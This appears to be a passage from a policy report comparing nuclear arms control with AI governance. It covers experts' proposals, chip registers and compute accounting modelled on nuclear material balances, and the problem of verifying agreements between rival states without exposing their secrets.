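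*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* identifies three obstacles to AI arms control. Private companies lead the development of AI and may undervalue national interests. AI is digital, and small laboratories can advance it. It also changes so fast that an agreement may be out of date by the time negotiators finish it. The paper still recommends both domestic and international measures: that Congress set up a commission of AI, military and policy experts, that developers put new models through extensive stress tests, and that Washington begin serious talks with Beijing.

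Among well-known nuclear specialists, Kissinger and Allison have come closest to the position that the critics attack. They regarded China as the only other AI superpower and gave the US and Chinese governments the central role in any international agreement. But their proposals also covered companies, since the mandatory tests would have bound developers even if the talks with China failed.

Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, makes the case for nuclear experts most openly. Andrew Jones wrote for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank in London with a large nuclear programme. He accepts that nuclear institutions cannot simply be repeated for AI, but sees that as a reason for nuclear experts to take the lead in adapting them. His suggestions are fairly modest:

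- Nuclear experts could help AI companies improve their "responsible scaling policies." In these voluntary documents, a company sets out how it will guard against catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, as its models become more capable.
- They could invite company staff to policy workshops and to unofficial diplomatic meetings, where experts from rival countries talk with or without officials present.
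- Governments could learn from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates controls on nuclear exports, when they restrict exports of AI technology.

The first two suggestions concern companies directly, and the last relies on national export laws. Jones argues less convincingly that nuclear experts are well placed to do this work because AI experts reportedly trust non-governmental and international organizations more than private firms. Trusting such organizations in general does not imply trusting nuclear specialists. His article is partly an appeal for a larger role for his own field.

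Panda and James McKeon, who also has a background in nuclear weapons policy, concentrate on verification. They think the people designing technical checks for AI are doing necessary work but may struggle to turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. They therefore advise preparing the technical methods now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, defining terms carefully, and setting up an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. Their checks would have to cover "domestic firms and international competitors alike," because a government needs to know whether its own companies, as well as its rivals, are keeping their promises. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also draws warnings for AI from the history of arms control.

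Panda rejects the analogy as a general guide but recommends one part of it. These positions are compatible if domestic rules come first and preparation for international checks continues alongside them. Critics therefore cannot sort nuclear specialists neatly into supporters and opponents of the nuclear model.

The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group that has promoted nuclear agreements for half a century, has published a similarly mixed proposal in its journal, Arms Control Today. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a new initiative whose organizers want governments, AI firms, security experts and others concerned with human survival to shape the technology together, before decisions made today limit what is possible later. The name comes from arms control, but the organizers give companies a role that missile manufacturers never had in negotiations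 between Washington and Moscow.

### A roundtable in Washington

The closest thing to a collective view comes from a Federation of American Scientists meeting on February 10, 2026. More than 60 people from nuclear policy, national security and AI policy attended, including some from industry and government. They found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons informative but incomplete. They doubted that anyone could build a full counterpart to the nuclear nonproliferation system, and thought that IAEA-style models might not suit AI.

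Participants suggested alternatives for both companies and states. They thought the US government should rely partly on existing corporate law and on tort law, which lets people sue for harm. They wanted AI companies to set voluntary limits, such as refusing to let their systems control a nuclear launch. Internationally, several speakers favoured starting with small areas of agreement, exchanges among allies and regular meetings of experts. The Federation drew its policy options from the discussion and recommended confidence-building measures and "layered governance that can grow over time."

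A meeting organized by one of the oldest nuclear policy groups ended up recommending tort law, but many of the participants came from other fields, so it does not show what nuclear specialists alone think. Nobody took a vote, and the Federation's staff wrote the summary. In it, they thank contributors including Matt Korda, who had already opposed an IAEA for AI in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event. The institute has often called for strong international controls, so there is no obvious reason to think its funding explains the participants' scepticism about an "IAEA for AI."

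### Proposals about military AI

Agreements between states are a natural way to deal with military AI. Only governments command nuclear forces, so a company cannot promise that a human will decide whether to launch. Domestic liability law does not stop a rival from mistaking a computer fault for an attack. A nuclear specialist who proposes a hotline for such incidents is therefore not neglecting private developers, and critics who cite such proposals as evidence of a fixation on treaties overstate their case.

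Ted Fujimoto, an AI researcher, and Jacob Benz, who has worked on verification for nuclear arms control, both work at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Their paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* confines its proposal to systems that national armed forces develop or use. They acknowledge that limiting compute for all frontier models could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness, and suggest that limiting only military systems would avoid much of this harm. They also hypothesize that compute indicates danger better in military applications than in AI generally, and ask researchers to test this.

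Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge that arms control is unprepared for AI. They compare military AI with biological weapons, for which the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. In both fields, many governments and firms are involved, knowledge is widespread, and the same research has civilian and military uses. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject nonproliferation as a framework for AI governance, but they and a colleague also proposed such measures for military AI in 2020.

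A limit on military systems alone would miss most of the computing behind a model that a company trains for civilian customers and an army later adopts. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. The parties would have to count civilian training as well, or accept that the limit covers only part of what makes a military system capable.

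Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University avoid this problem by recommending limits on what governments do with AI. Both take part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019 and that helps inform official discussions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their recommendations, which they published that September.

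Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. A system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the strike. Jiang wanted both governments to bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two sides could not use the same phrase for different degrees of automation.

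These ideas build on a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly endorsed the new proposals. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, is among those who question whether the existing US-China crisis line is much use. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak before the leadership has decided on a response. An incident involving AI could escalate well before the leadership decides.

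Neither Sisson nor Jiang is clearly nuclear-trained, although their proposals draw on Cold War practice. AsiaOne reports that the arms control department of China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. Arms control officials therefore have a recognized role in China's AI diplomacy, but they do not necessarily write the rules for Chinese companies. The United States divides responsibility for AI among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies.

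Perry World House, the global policy centre Horowitz directs at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project in 2026 on agreements about AI in nuclear forces. The centre has doubts about rebuilding the superpower treaties, but it thinks there may be more room for cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. The project will look for measures that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

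The centre also considers two common objections exaggerated. The first is the speed of AI, which worried Kissinger and Allison. Perry World House replies that the pace at which armed forces can absorb new technology matters more, and is slow enough for an agreement to remain relevant for years. The second is the role of private firms. Because the technology has commercial origins, some of its standards and testing methods are already public, so governments can refer to them without exposing classified programmes. Both replies are reasonable for AI in nuclear command but much weaker for frontier AI in general, since millions of people can start using a new commercial model on the day of its release.

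### The call to regulate AI like nuclear weapons

In September 2026 the news agency AFP reported a much broader demand, in a story that Digital Journal published in English as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The candidate was Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated to succeed António Guterres. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the story, identifies her as a former Ecuadorian trade minister and ambassador to Washington. Nothing in that career makes her nuclear-trained, though readers of the headline might have assumed that the candidate was Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, whom Argentina had nominated for the same post.

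A-Baki said that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China had to agree on AI's future. She thought raising awareness would be easy because "everyone" now knows that AI is a problem. In 2023, Stewart had asked for agreement on what the problem is, which is harder to achieve than awareness. A-Baki did not describe an inspectorate, a limit or any other mechanism, so her statement is better evidence that nuclear comparisons appeal to politicians than that a particular institution has support. Like Altman and Guterres, who also called for a nuclear-style system, she comes from outside the nuclear field.

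### The positions compared

The table lists the main positions. "Partly" means that only one member of a team clearly qualifies as nuclear-trained, or that a person's career has only partly concerned nuclear weapons.

| Who | Nuclear-trained? | Main recommendation | Whom it would bind | View of treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in general or frontier AI** | | | | |
| Stewart, 2023 | Yes | Establish what the threat is | Nobody yet | Premature without agreement on the threat |
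| Afina and Lewis, 2023 | Partly | Oversight of releases, plus a scientific or standards body | Developers | IAEA-style checks would not work |
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | Yes | Stress tests and talks with China | Developers and two governments | Worth pursuing, but difficult |
| Jones, 2025 | Unclear | Better company policies, export controls and norms | Companies and exporting states | Nuclear models need adapting |
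| LaRoche and Panda, 2026 | Yes | Govern AI at home first | Domestic developers | A later and less urgent task |
| Panda and McKeon, 2026 | Yes | Prepare verification and exchange expertise | Companies and rival states | Politics is the main obstacle |
| Gibbons, 2026 | Yes | Give the US government time to address threats | Mainly American companies | Warns against nuclear framing |
| Kozyulin, 2026 | Partly | None beyond his objection | Nobody | A ban would be nearly impossible to check |
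| A-Baki, 2026 | No | Regulate AI like nuclear weapons | States, above all the US and China | Strongly in favour of an agreement |
| **Military AI** | | | | |
| Fujimoto and Benz, 2026 | Partly | Research on verification, confidence-building, perhaps compute limits | Armed forces | Useful, but not ready |
| Sisson and Jiang, 2026 | Not clearly | Human control and a hotline | The US and Chinese governments | Favour specific commitments |
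| Perry World House, 2026 | Mixed institution | New agreements on AI in nuclear forces | Nuclear-armed states | The old approach is unlikely to return |

Among the people who clearly qualify as nuclear specialists, only Kissinger and Allison made an agreement between states a central part of a plan for AI in general. Amandeep Singh Gill partly fits with them because he promoted a UN agency while working at the UN, although he did not want a copy of the IAEA either.

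### How far these views represent the profession

What Lewis, Panda and Gibbons wrote shows that a career in nuclear policy does not reliably lead people to recommend treaties and overlook companies. This selection cannot show what proportion of nuclear specialists agree with them, because nobody has surveyed the profession on the question.

The selection probably leans toward critics of the analogy. Stewart, Afina and Lewis were responding to a fashionable proposal, and specialists who thought it sensible had less reason to write about it. Panda also took part in four of the works from 2026, so counting publications would make his opinion look more common than it is. Nuclear specialists may also have a professional interest in either answer. They can defend the special status of nuclear weapons by insisting that nothing else resembles them, or gain new work and funding by showing that nuclear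 experience applies to AI.

Specialists who advise governments in private are mostly missing from this section, as are serving safeguards inspectors and weapons laboratory staff, who seldom publish opinions on policy. Some of these people may favour treaties much more strongly than the academics and think-tank fellows who write for policy magazines.

The largest gap concerns China. Jiang is the only Chinese expert in the table, and nuclear weapons are not clearly his main field. Yet Chinese arms control officials are responsible for their country's AI diplomacy, and their views would matter more to any agreement with the United States than those of most Americans who have published on the subject.

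## How would counting compute work, and how closely does it resemble counting nuclear material?

Counting compute is the most concrete proposal that defenders of the nuclear analogy have. A register of AI chips would work much like the accounts that nuclear operators keep for fuel assemblies, because chips are objects that an inspector can find and count. Finding out what the chips have computed is harder, and the methods for it come mostly from machine-learning researchers. Neither a chip register nor these methods can track a finished model after someone has copied it.

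### How nuclear accounts work

Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that uranium and plutonium do not simply disappear. An operator divides a plant into areas and keeps a separate account for each. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* guides states in keeping accounts for each area, each facility and the country as a whole, and in preparing the reports they send to the agency. At the end of an accounting period, staff work out a balance in four steps:

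1. They start with the stock they measured at the beginning of the period.
2. They add everything that came in.
3. They subtract everything that went out.
4. They measure what is actually there and subtract that too.

The remainder is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the formula as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

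Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. Its books show 520 kg. If staff measure 517 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for.

How worrying a difference is depends on the form of the material. In an area that holds only countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and DOE treats anything else as a problem to investigate. Powders and liquids have to be measured, and no scale or chemical sample is exact. Measurement error alone could produce a difference of 3 kg, so inspectors ask whether the difference is larger than that error can explain.

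The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what a state needs to make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% can hide a significant quantity. Baker records that critics consider the official figures too high and think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much. Ankit Panda is right that physics gives the IAEA a firmer threshold than anyone has for AI, but the exact number still depends on judgement.

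The agency inspects material every month, every three months or every year, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Inspectors first make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which can show whether a lot is missing from a few. They then measure a random sample precisely to detect small amounts taken from many containers. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection. Seals and cameras reduce the work, because an intact seal means the last count still holds.

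Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The same safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, which negotiators had not designed them to find. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built such facilities while the agency was checking their declared ones, and part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to sites inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, states negotiated the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors much wider access. Even so, the IAEA learned of secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from national intelligence agencies.

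### Why researchers chose compute

The idea of governing AI through its hardware did not start with nuclear specialists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names Tim Hwang, who writes on technology policy, as one of the first to draw attention to it, in 2018. The paper's 19 contributors came from OpenAI, universities and institutes for AI governance, law and existential risk, and none listed a nuclear organization as an affiliation.

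They compare compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and argue that compute is the easiest to govern for four reasons:

- **It is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that consume a great deal of power.
- **It is excludable.** A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas nobody can easily take back a published algorithm.
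- **It is quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run.
- **Its supply chain is concentrated.** Very few companies can carry out some of the steps in making an advanced chip.

Chips compare well with nuclear equipment on concentration of supply. Sastry and colleagues cite a finding that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while a single company handles some steps in the chip supply chain.

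Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, two of the best-known nuclear-trained experts, had argued the opposite a few months earlier. They wrote that rivals could count nuclear weapons because the weapons were physical objects, but that the essence of AI is "conceptual." Sastry and colleagues, who are researchers from the AI field, quote this passage while arguing that compute can be counted and that trustworthy records of its use could make strong international agreements possible.

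### Keeping similar books for chips

Compute accounting would also have four steps, although no single proposal sets them out in quite this form:

1. **Register the chips.** Manufacturers give each advanced chip an identifier that is hard to forge, and enter its owner and location in a register.
2. **Track transfers.** Manufacturers, sellers and resellers report each change of hands, and auditors look for chips that have gone astray.
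3. **Record use.** Data centres log how long the chips ran and for whom. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already track chip-hours in order to bill their customers.
4. **Compare.** Inspectors add up the training that developers have reported and check it against what the registered chips could have done.

The first two steps produce a balance just like the nuclear one: opening stock plus deliveries, minus chips shipped or destroyed, minus chips that inspectors find. Because chips are countable items, the balance should be zero.

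In an appendix on the analogy, however, Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because it is where processing happens, and that a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Data passes through a chip, and no one proposes to account for it by weight, as the IAEA routinely does for uranium and plutonium.

The nearest nuclear precedent for a chip register is therefore the unusual 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. According to Baker, it extended monitoring to the areas where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones. It also required Iran to seek approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Iran accepted these terms in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the terms would have expired after 10 to 25 years, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. Inspectors know how to track processing equipment, but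 states have agreed to such tracking far less often than to accounting for nuclear material.

### A worked example

To get from chips to training, inspectors need a formula:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

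Suppose an agreement covers any training run of 10^26 operations or more. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 10^15 operations a second. With an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the calculation runs as follows:

- One chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.
- A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.
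- A developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs some 32,000 chips.

Suppose a country has registered a million of these chips and 1 percent are missing. Those 10,000 chips could complete the same run in about 290 days. If 100,000 were missing, it would take 29 days. These times resemble what nuclear analysts call breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and they likewise help determine how often to count. With 10,000 chips missing, a yearly count might come too late, while a count every three months would leave time to react.

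The result depends heavily on utilization. Shavit assumes that a cheater could use every chip at full speed, which is the safe assumption for an inspector. At that speed, the 10,000 missing chips would need only 116 days.

Inspectors could discover the loss without checking all million chips. Baker proposes that they pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the owner to produce those chips. If 1 percent are missing, a request for 230 chips has a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. That chance would be almost the same for ten million chips, because it depends on the proportion missing. However, the sample is drawn from the register, so this check cannot detect chips that left the factory without being registered.

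Operations are much harder to count exactly than chips. If inspectors could establish a declared 100,000-chip data centre's average utilization over a year only to within five percentage points, that uncertainty would amount to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than the whole forbidden run. Chips can be counted like fuel assemblies, so any discrepancy stands out, but operations have to be estimated, like plutonium in solution, and a dangerous amount can go missing within the measurement error.

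Electricity use provides a separate check. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating a data centre's operations from its energy use, but acknowledge that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

### Baker's argument from the nuclear record

Baker lists the obstacles that checks on AI chips would probably meet. For each one, he looks for a nuclear agreement that faced an equal or worse obstacle, that states adopted anyway, and that worked. Where he finds one, he considers the obstacle manageable. He does not claim that AI closely resembles nuclear technology. The three main obstacles are cost, a lack of legal authority and precedent, and secrecy, which raises the large separate question of whether rivals can inspect each other without exposing their secrets.

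Baker compares the scale and cost of inspecting chips and nuclear material. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year around 2020, while the estimates he found for the number of large data centres range from 100 to 1,000. He assumes, very cautiously, that a violator could use any of 2.5 billion chips worldwide. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a serious violation. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items in its yearly inventories. Interruptions to data centres would cost roughly 0.006 percent of the world's economic output, against 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. Baker calls these approximations extremely rough, and they leave out the cost of redesigning chips, but they suggest that the number of inspections would not make the idea fail.

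Baker argues that states accepted strict checks gradually. The IAEA began with research reactors, later covered every declared facility, and looked seriously for undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited system for AI early, with legal powers that states can extend when they become more worried.

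Baker also works out how chip accounts could function, mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. At a chip factory, instruments on the machines would record output, and auditors would look for undeclared purchases of raw materials. Monitors at the gates would check what left, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. Data centres would have to keep new chips for a minimum time before passing them on, so that an owner could not answer every request to inspect a chip by saying it had just been shipped. Inspectors would watch the destruction of old chips, since an owner might report chips as melted down and keep using them. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering. He offers the scheme to prove that reliable chip accounts are possible and does not recommend it as policy.

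Baker's argument has two weak points. First, the nuclear record includes only the violations that became known. Baker recognizes this but doubts that many successful weapons programmes remain unknown, because states that want to deter others or gain prestige have reason to reveal their weapons. Second, he describes the Additional Protocol's ability to detect secret weapons work as nearly untested. If few states have tried to cheat, the system may have deterred them, or few may have been determined to cheat in the first place.

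The larger problem is that nuclear history shows only that states once accepted comparable burdens, and they did so after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Baker concedes that governments are probably less willing to accept such burdens for AI while they regard its dangers as a low priority. His conclusion also depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check a chip, which nuclear experience cannot guarantee.

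### Checking what a chip did

Shavit, then a machine-learning researcher at Harvard, proposed a check based on a model's parameters, also called weights. During training, the weights sit in the chips' memory and change constantly.

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the weights it is holding. The software stores a hash of the copy, which is a short code that practically nobody could reproduce from different data.
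2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors select chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer has to show which training run produced each set of weights. Inspectors then check whether that run followed the rules.

The method works only if a developer cannot fake a record of permitted training for a forbidden model. Shavit considers this plausible because the data and settings determine the final weights almost exactly, and the number of possible weights is enormous. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors need tests that can expose a false record with less compute. Shavit left the design of those tests as an open problem.

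Larger training runs take far fewer inspections to detect, because they have to involve more chips. For an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 24,300 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but only 60 to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Shavit also estimated that detecting any run of 10^25 operations in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per person, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate dates from 2023, and the number of inspectors needed would rise with the number and speed of the world's chips.

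The system would not cover every chip. Hundreds of thousands had already left the factory by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network or, for example, modelling the climate. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only those chips that the owner had agreed to let inspectors monitor.

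### What existed by 2026

No international agreement in force obliges states to declare their AI chips, which would be the first step in counting them. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It did not provide for inspectors to count the chips, so it did not test whether declarations could be verified.

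Some versions of the security features that Shavit's method needs, such as a check that a chip runs only approved software, are already in common commercial use. Shavit notes that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. These features protect customers and manufacturers against ordinary attackers, but under an AI agreement they would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

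Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how far the technology had come. Mauricio Baker had by then moved to RAND, and the team reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Features inside the chip** | The chip keeps a protected log of its activity | Some features common, but severe security problems remain |
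| **Network taps** | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | Needs further design and testing |
| **Physical sensors** | Meters record power use, and inspectors repeat parts of the computation | Technical problems unsolved |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations | Usable with little preparation |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
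| **National intelligence** | States spy on each other | In use for other agreements |

The methods closest to nuclear accounting were the least ready. Baker and colleagues concluded that a state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress, and that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They list predicting the utilization and power consumption of a given AI task as an open problem. In the worked example, whether inspectors can notice 10^26 missing operations depends on that prediction. One practical advantage of sensors and network taps is that engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use.

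Some of these gaps may have narrowed since July 2025. But in 2026 Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who know how long nuclear verification took to develop, were still urging governments to start preparing the technical methods. Sastry and colleagues had suggested pilot studies modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tried out ways of monitoring nuclear tests. Governments would learn more from a similar trial in data centres than from another design on paper.

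### Where the comparison fails

Chips emit no radiation, which, according to Sastry and colleagues, makes them harder to detect at ports and borders than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles long after the equipment has gone. At three undeclared sites in Iran, they found particles that the government struggled to explain. A working data centre gives off heat and draws a lot of power, which satellites or grid records may reveal, but Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could put it underground or inside a power station. Once the machines are gone, little remains to show what they computed. Shavit's stored hashes are meant to provide a lasting trace like the one uranium leaves naturally, but they exist only on chips whose software creates them.

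Chips also have many ordinary uses. Inspectors can measure how highly a sample of uranium has been enriched, which narrows down what its owner could want it for. But two training runs of the same size, on hardware that looks the same, can produce a medical assistant and a tool for breaking into computer systems. Patterns of activity give some clues about how chips are being used. For example, chips that serve a finished model to customers need constant internet traffic, while chips that train one usually read data stored nearby. A count of operations measures only the size of a run, so someone has to test the resulting model to learn whether it is dangerous. Some specialized models may be dangerous after relatively little training. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling, so a threshold in operations becomes outdated, unlike the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

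Remote use creates a problem that nuclear inspectors have never faced. Uranium has to be inside the centrifuge that enriches it, so the IAEA can hold the host country responsible. Most AI developers rent chips and use them over the internet, so a company can train a model in another country without moving any equipment. A register of chip owners and locations would not reveal this. Sastry and colleagues discuss several options without prescribing any, including a rule that cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks must, and report heavy use to regulators. Several owners could also share one training run so that an audit of any single owner would find few of the chips involved. Shavit proposes sampling the whole world's chips as if they were one stock, which takes many more inspections and requires nearly every country with large data centres to take part.

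The analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram removed from one place is no longer there, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory shows a loss. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons, where design information alone has often not been enough to build a bomb because a state still needs the material. A copied model works without new training. They conclude that governments need strong computer security and rules that apply before dangerous weights become widely available. Compute accounts can help detect a large training run, but they can do almost nothing about the spread of the weights afterwards.

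Chips are easier to deal with than nuclear material in one respect. Missing plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, whereas a missing chip loses much of its value as faster ones appear. Baker suggests that owners could store retired chips until they are obsolete, so that inspectors need not supervise their destruction. An early mistake in the chip register would therefore matter less over time, provided that new chips do not go missing too.

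### Who contributed which parts

The method has several sources:

| Part of the method | Where it comes from | What it becomes for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring stocks and facilities | IAEA safeguards and missile treaties | A register of chips, owners and data centres |
| Seals, serial numbers and cameras | Nuclear inspections | Tamper-evident packaging and chip identifiers |
| Random inspection | Nuclear practice, financial audits and general statistics | Checks on a sample of registered chips |
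| Monitoring factory gates | The INF Treaty | Monitoring chip factories |
| Thresholds in operations | Machine-learning research on how ability grows with compute | A counterpart to the significant quantity |
| Weight snapshots and training records | Machine learning and cryptography | Evidence of what a chip computed |
| Identifying customers | Banking rules | Reports on who rents large amounts of compute |

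Shavit and Baker published within weeks of each other in the spring of 2023, and each cites the other. Shavit, a machine-learning researcher, presents the NPT and the IAEA as proof that states can separate peaceful from dangerous uses of the same equipment. Baker, who studied the nuclear cases, takes his technical approach to chips largely from Shavit, and his formula for the number of inspections is a variant of Shavit's. Wasil and colleagues cite precedents beyond nuclear verification, including the rewards that American regulators pay to whistleblowers on securities fraud, bank reports of suspicious payments, and economists' use of electricity consumption to question China's growth figures.

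The general procedure for counting compute comes from nuclear practice. States declare what they have, inspectors check a sample, and unexplained differences lead to further questions. People from outside the nuclear field sought out this procedure and applied it to chips. It helped much less with determining what a computer has been doing, a task for which Baker found no obvious nuclear counterpart.

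## Could rival states check an AI agreement without exposing their secrets?

Rival states could probably check a promise to announce very large training runs, because those runs need chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Nobody has yet shown that a state can check what its rival trains in those buildings without learning secrets it could exploit. Engineers have designed safeguards for those secrets, but most are unbuilt or untested against a determined government.

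*Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, outlines ways of checking an agreement that it considers workable. It argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky for the states that join. It also predicts that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, would face severe political difficulty. This is a problem for plans that limit only military systems, because armed forces are the least willing to let a rival look at their equipment.

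### Why inspections can endanger the inspected state

Rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so saves both sides money and either can prove its good faith by admitting inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors also learn things that could be used against the state they inspect. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also helps the inspectors' side plan an attack on the base.

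Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

- S is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheater would lose.
- G is what new weapons would be worth to the cheater, compared with its position after the agreement collapsed.
- λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period.
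- τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.
- k is the cost of the programme, and δ is the weight the state gives to the next period.

The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success and the rival's spies have a 20 percent chance of detecting it. The chance of exposure is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 28 percent. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 80 percent, the chance of exposure rises to 82 percent. Other things being equal, an agreement about a third as valuable would then be enough to deter cheating.

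But inspections also reveal a state's weaknesses to its rival, so the inspected state would do worse in a conflict. If this disadvantage is large enough, the rival gains more by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned than by keeping it. In the worst case, no level of inspection works, because any level strict enough to prevent cheating also reveals enough to invite an attack.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed his weapons programmes also guarded him. Washington was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, even though he no longer had banned programmes to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden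 weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. They failed to limit military aircraft. A factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. A large AI data centre is about as conspicuous as a battleship under construction, but its purpose is as hard to judge from outside as that of an aircraft factory.

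The INF Treaty is the main encouraging case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed continuous inspection of a single production site, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The treaty therefore needed a change of political judgement as well as better equipment.

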